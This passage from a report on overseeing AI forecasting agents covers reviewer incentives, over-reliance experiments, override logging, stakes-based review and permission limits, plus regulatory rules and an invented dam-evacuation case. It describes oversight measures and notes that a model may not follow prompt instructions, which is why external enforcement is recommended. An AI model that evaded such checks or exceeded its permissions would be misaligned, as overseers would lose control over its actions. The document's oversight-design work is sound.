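Suppose the reviewer would be right 80% of the time and the agent is right 72%. If E is 1 and S is 10, the threshold is 70% and the reviewer accepts the agent's forecast. If S is 50, the threshold is 78% and the reviewer does the work. The organisation may have millions at stake, but this doesn't change the reviewer's behaviour unless the reviewer bears some of the consequences.

Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's help, and tested bonuses for correct independent answers. Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's answer without trying the task 51% of the time. A bonus on every photograph cut this to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many people had already decided that the AI was right, and chose to "solve" the task only to collect the money. A bonus only where the AI had low confidence cut acceptance without trying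 to 20% and raised accuracy to 65.3%. On the photographs that people classified more accurately than the AI, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. An organisation that copied this design for forecasts would need to know where the agent is weak.

The organisation can also have reviewers write down their own estimate before they see the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an answer. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, and gave the most help to people who enjoy hard thinking. People tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it.

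Recording estimates before seeing the agent's forecast also protects the independence of each analyst's judgment. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their combined judgment worse, because their estimates lost the differences that make averaging useful. If five analysts record their estimates first, the organisation keeps five partly independent forecasts as well as the agent's.

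Still, people can defer to a wrong AI even after recording their own answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors make a diagnosis, see the AI's, and then decide. When the two disagreed and the AI was wrong, doctors who had just reported high trust in it switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses.

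The opposite danger is that people become attached to their first guess. In Ming's forecasting pilot, the nine people who used a model to check a prior guess did worse than people with no AI. Reviewers would work in a similar way under an estimate-first rule. However, the sample was tiny and people chose their own way of working, so checking a prior guess may not have caused the bad results. One way to avoid both dangers is to combine the reviewer's estimate and the AI's forecast using a fixed formula, with weights based on past accuracy, so that the reviewer doesn't decide how much their own estimate counts.

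Hiding the agent's answer altogether seems to go too far. Ming gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model scored 0.149 (lower is better), about the same as people without AI and worse than the 0.104 scored by copiers with an ordinary model. Users rated their satisfaction with the question-asking model at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

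An organisation can also appoint a critic to argue against the forecast. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in this role often struggle to argue for views they don't hold, and their objections can be superficial. It describes an experiment in which an AI critic improved a group's risk predictions under the right conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), some junior members said an AI critic gave minority opinions a little more power, but senior members found it less useful over time.

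Srinivasan and Thomason measured the effect of counter-arguments more directly. Doctors and lay people answering science questions saw reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when they had just reported trust above 8 out of 10. In these moments, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8–20%. Showing counter-arguments every time helped less. A compulsory ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance among the lay people. Each group had only 20 doctors, and everyone learned the right answer after every case, which forecasters do not.

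*From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding an AI-written analysis to an AI's recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the recommendation. A critic should therefore look for specific faults, such as five articles that all rely on one source, rather than only add more analysis. It should also search for evidence separately from the agent, because a critic that runs on the same model and reads the same documents may miss the same errors.

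Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to stop the decision. The experiments above did not test authority, because every participant was free to disagree. A junior analyst who has to explain disagreements to a minister, but not agreements, has a strong reason to agree. Requiring a short written reason for both would reduce this imbalance.

### Keeping a log and scoring overrides

An organisation needs a log to find out whether its reviewers improve the agent's forecasts. For each question, the log should record the exact wording, the time, the agent's version and forecast, the reviewer's first estimate, the final forecast, the reason for any change, the action taken and the outcome. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that manual changes to business forecasts can introduce bias and overreaction, and that people sometimes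 do not document them.

To check whether a reviewer's changes help, the organisation can compare the agent's forecasts with the final forecasts on only the questions where the reviewer made a change. Suppose a reviewer changed 40 of 400 forecasts, and on those 40 the agent's Brier score was 0.16 and the final score was 0.20. The changes made those forecasts less accurate, but the average score over all 400 questions worsened by only 0.004, which is easy to miss.

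*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies, in which small human adjustments to computer forecasts tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. Perhaps people made large adjustments only when they knew something specific, such as a planned promotion, and small ones out of habit. An organisation could therefore require anyone who changes a forecast to name a fact that the agent lacked or misread, and separately score any changes made without one.

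If the organisation scores reviewers only on their overrides, they may become too timid to make them, since nobody can blame them for an error they left in place. To avoid this, the organisation can also score them on the forecasts they approved. It should judge them on many cases, because a good override will often look wrong afterwards.

### Testing the agent on the organisation's own questions

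A public ranking shows how well an agent forecasts the ranking's questions, but an aid organisation needs to know how well the agent forecasts food shortages in the countries where the organisation works. To find out, the organisation can have its staff and the agent both forecast these shortages for some months, without acting on the agent's forecasts.

This takes more questions than many organisations expect. Suppose the difference between the agent's and the staff's Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05, the agency needs about

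7.8 × (0.2 / 0.05)² ≈ 125

independent resolved questions. At three a week, that takes about ten months, and the developer may replace the agent before then. Rerunning the new version on the old questions would be quicker, but it is a backtest and can leak the answers.

The agency should score decisions as well as forecasts. As Xu and colleagues point out, the consequences of failure differ between fields, and a late warning does a different kind of harm from a badly calibrated probability. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a study of bakeries in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but also lowered sales, as can happen when a bakery sells out early and has nothing left for later customers.

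### Matching review to the stakes

No organisation can review every forecast thoroughly, and a reviewer with 200 forecasts a day will soon approve them by reflex. The sensible course is to concentrate effort where a mistake would be expensive and hard to undo:

| Decision | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reversible | Ordering extra stock | Check a sample afterwards |
| Costly but reversible | Rerouting ships | Check the main evidence first |
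| Dangerous or irreversible | Evacuating a town | Separate estimate, critic, second source and a named person who decides |

This table should also include doing nothing. If a ministry ignores a threat because of a 2% forecast, the consequences may be irreversible, yet there is no order or payment for anyone to approve. The organisation therefore needs to review some low forecasts too, particularly those just below its threshold for acting.

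Limiting an agent's permissions protects against errors that no reviewer sees. An agent that only needs to search and report should not have a trading account or access to a public alert system. If it must act, the organisation can limit the size of each action and the daily total, require a person's approval for anything above those limits, and make every forecast expire after a set time. These limits work best when the bank's or the alert system's own software enforces them, because a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. However, an agent that waits for approval will miss some opportunities to trade or give early warnings.

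A second source helps only if it relies on different evidence. A second agent that reads the same news is a weak check, and so is a market price that the first agent has already used, as in the Fed forecasts that relied on market trackers. Better choices include measurements, reports from the organisation's own staff, and a forecaster who has seen neither the agent's forecast nor the market price. If the sources conflict, the organisation should find out which fact explains the difference before averaging the numbers.

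### What an organisation loses by delegating

Harford objects that people who delegate a forecast miss the thinking behind it, which would be true even if the forecasts were perfect. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that people who compete in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarised. Harford thinks this is probably because forecasting well takes open-mindedness. People who only receive a number do not get these benefits.

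Losing forecasting skill could also weaken human review, because a reviewer who has not made a forecast for two years is unlikely to spot a bad one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves.

An organisation that never held scenario exercises does not lose their benefits by buying an agent, and the agent's forecasts may give it more to discuss. Organisations that do hold them can keep the benefits by discussing important questions before they open the agent's forecast, and by having staff forecast a few routine questions each month without it. They can also use these unaided forecasts to check whether staff are still good enough to review the agent.

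### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

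These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was August 2, 2026. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL includes human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed duties.

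Most forecasting will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which excludes many forecasts of war. It does cover general forecasts of elections, share prices, conflicts and floods, but these are not on the high-risk list, which includes credit scoring, some assessments of whether a person will commit a crime, and systems that dispatch emergency services. For general forecasts, the user's main duty is to support its staff's AI literacy. Data Protection Report notes that this duty already applies.

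The Act requires that people can be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do. When researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, AI advice still made them far less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer. An organisation would do better to adopt measures with a tested effect, such as well-timed counter-arguments.

American intelligence agencies have rules for analysis that apply whether or not AI contributed. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its present form in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "unlikely" (20–45%) and "very unlikely" (5–20%), so RAND's 20% for regime change in Iran lies on the boundary between the two. Directive 206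 requires analysts to cite their sources. An agent's list of 212 links might partly satisfy the citation rule, but it would not show which of the sources are credible.

Bank supervisors have long dealt with over-reliance on models, and their principles suit forecasting agents well. In SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and can get the model changed. According to the guidance, this depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. In SS1/23, which took effect in 2024, the Bank of England asks banks to rank models by importance and complexity and to match their checks to the rank. Supervisors wrote both texts with conventional models in mind, and they revise such guidance, so a bank should confirm which version applies and whether it covers language-model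 agents.

### An invented evacuation

Suppose heavy rain is filling a reservoir above a town, and a ministry must decide whether to evacuate. Evacuation would cost 10 million and prevent harm that the ministry values at 200 million, so by the cost-loss rule the ministry should evacuate if the risk of overflow is above 5%. The agent estimates a 3% chance that the dam will overflow within 48 hours.

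The agent is allowed to alert the duty engineer but not to message residents. Because a mistake could kill people, the ministry's rules require a full review even though the forecast recommends doing nothing. Before opening the agent's forecast, the engineer records an estimate of 12%, based mainly on a phone call just received from an inspector reporting a jammed spillway gate.

The log shows that the agent has done well on 60 flood questions, but only three of them involved damaged equipment. A critic finds that the four most reassuring articles the agent used all repeat one statement that the dam's operator issued before the gate jammed. The ministry then asks a second inspector to check the gate and reads the water level from its own gauge, which gives it evidence that did not come from the operator.

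The second inspector confirms the fault. The engineer judges that such a fault is five times as likely if the dam is going to overflow as if it isn't. The agent's forecast of 3% is equivalent to odds of 0.031. Multiplying these by five gives odds of 0.155, or a probability of 13%. Any ratio above 1.7 would put the probability over the ministry's threshold, so the engineer's estimate doesn't need to be exact. If the engineer had felt uneasy but had no new fact to offer, the ministry would have had to rely on the log of the engineer's past overrides.

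While the second inspector is on the way, the ministry opens shelters and moves hospital patients, steps it can easily reverse. It sets a deadline of 3 p.m. for the main decision because the roads will be dangerous after dark. The minister then orders the evacuation and signs the record.

If the dam holds, the agent's forecast will get a better Brier score than the ministry's, 0.001 against 0.017, and newspapers may report that officials ignored an AI that was right. But the dam was only about 1.1 times as likely to hold under the agent's figure as under the ministry's, so its holding is very weak evidence that the agent's forecast was better. In 100 such cases with a true risk of 13%, evacuating every time would cost 1,000 million and never evacuating would cost 2,600 million. About 87 of the evacuations would look unnecessary afterwards, and residents who had been through several might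 ignore the next order. The ministry should include that risk in the cost of evacuation when it sets its threshold.
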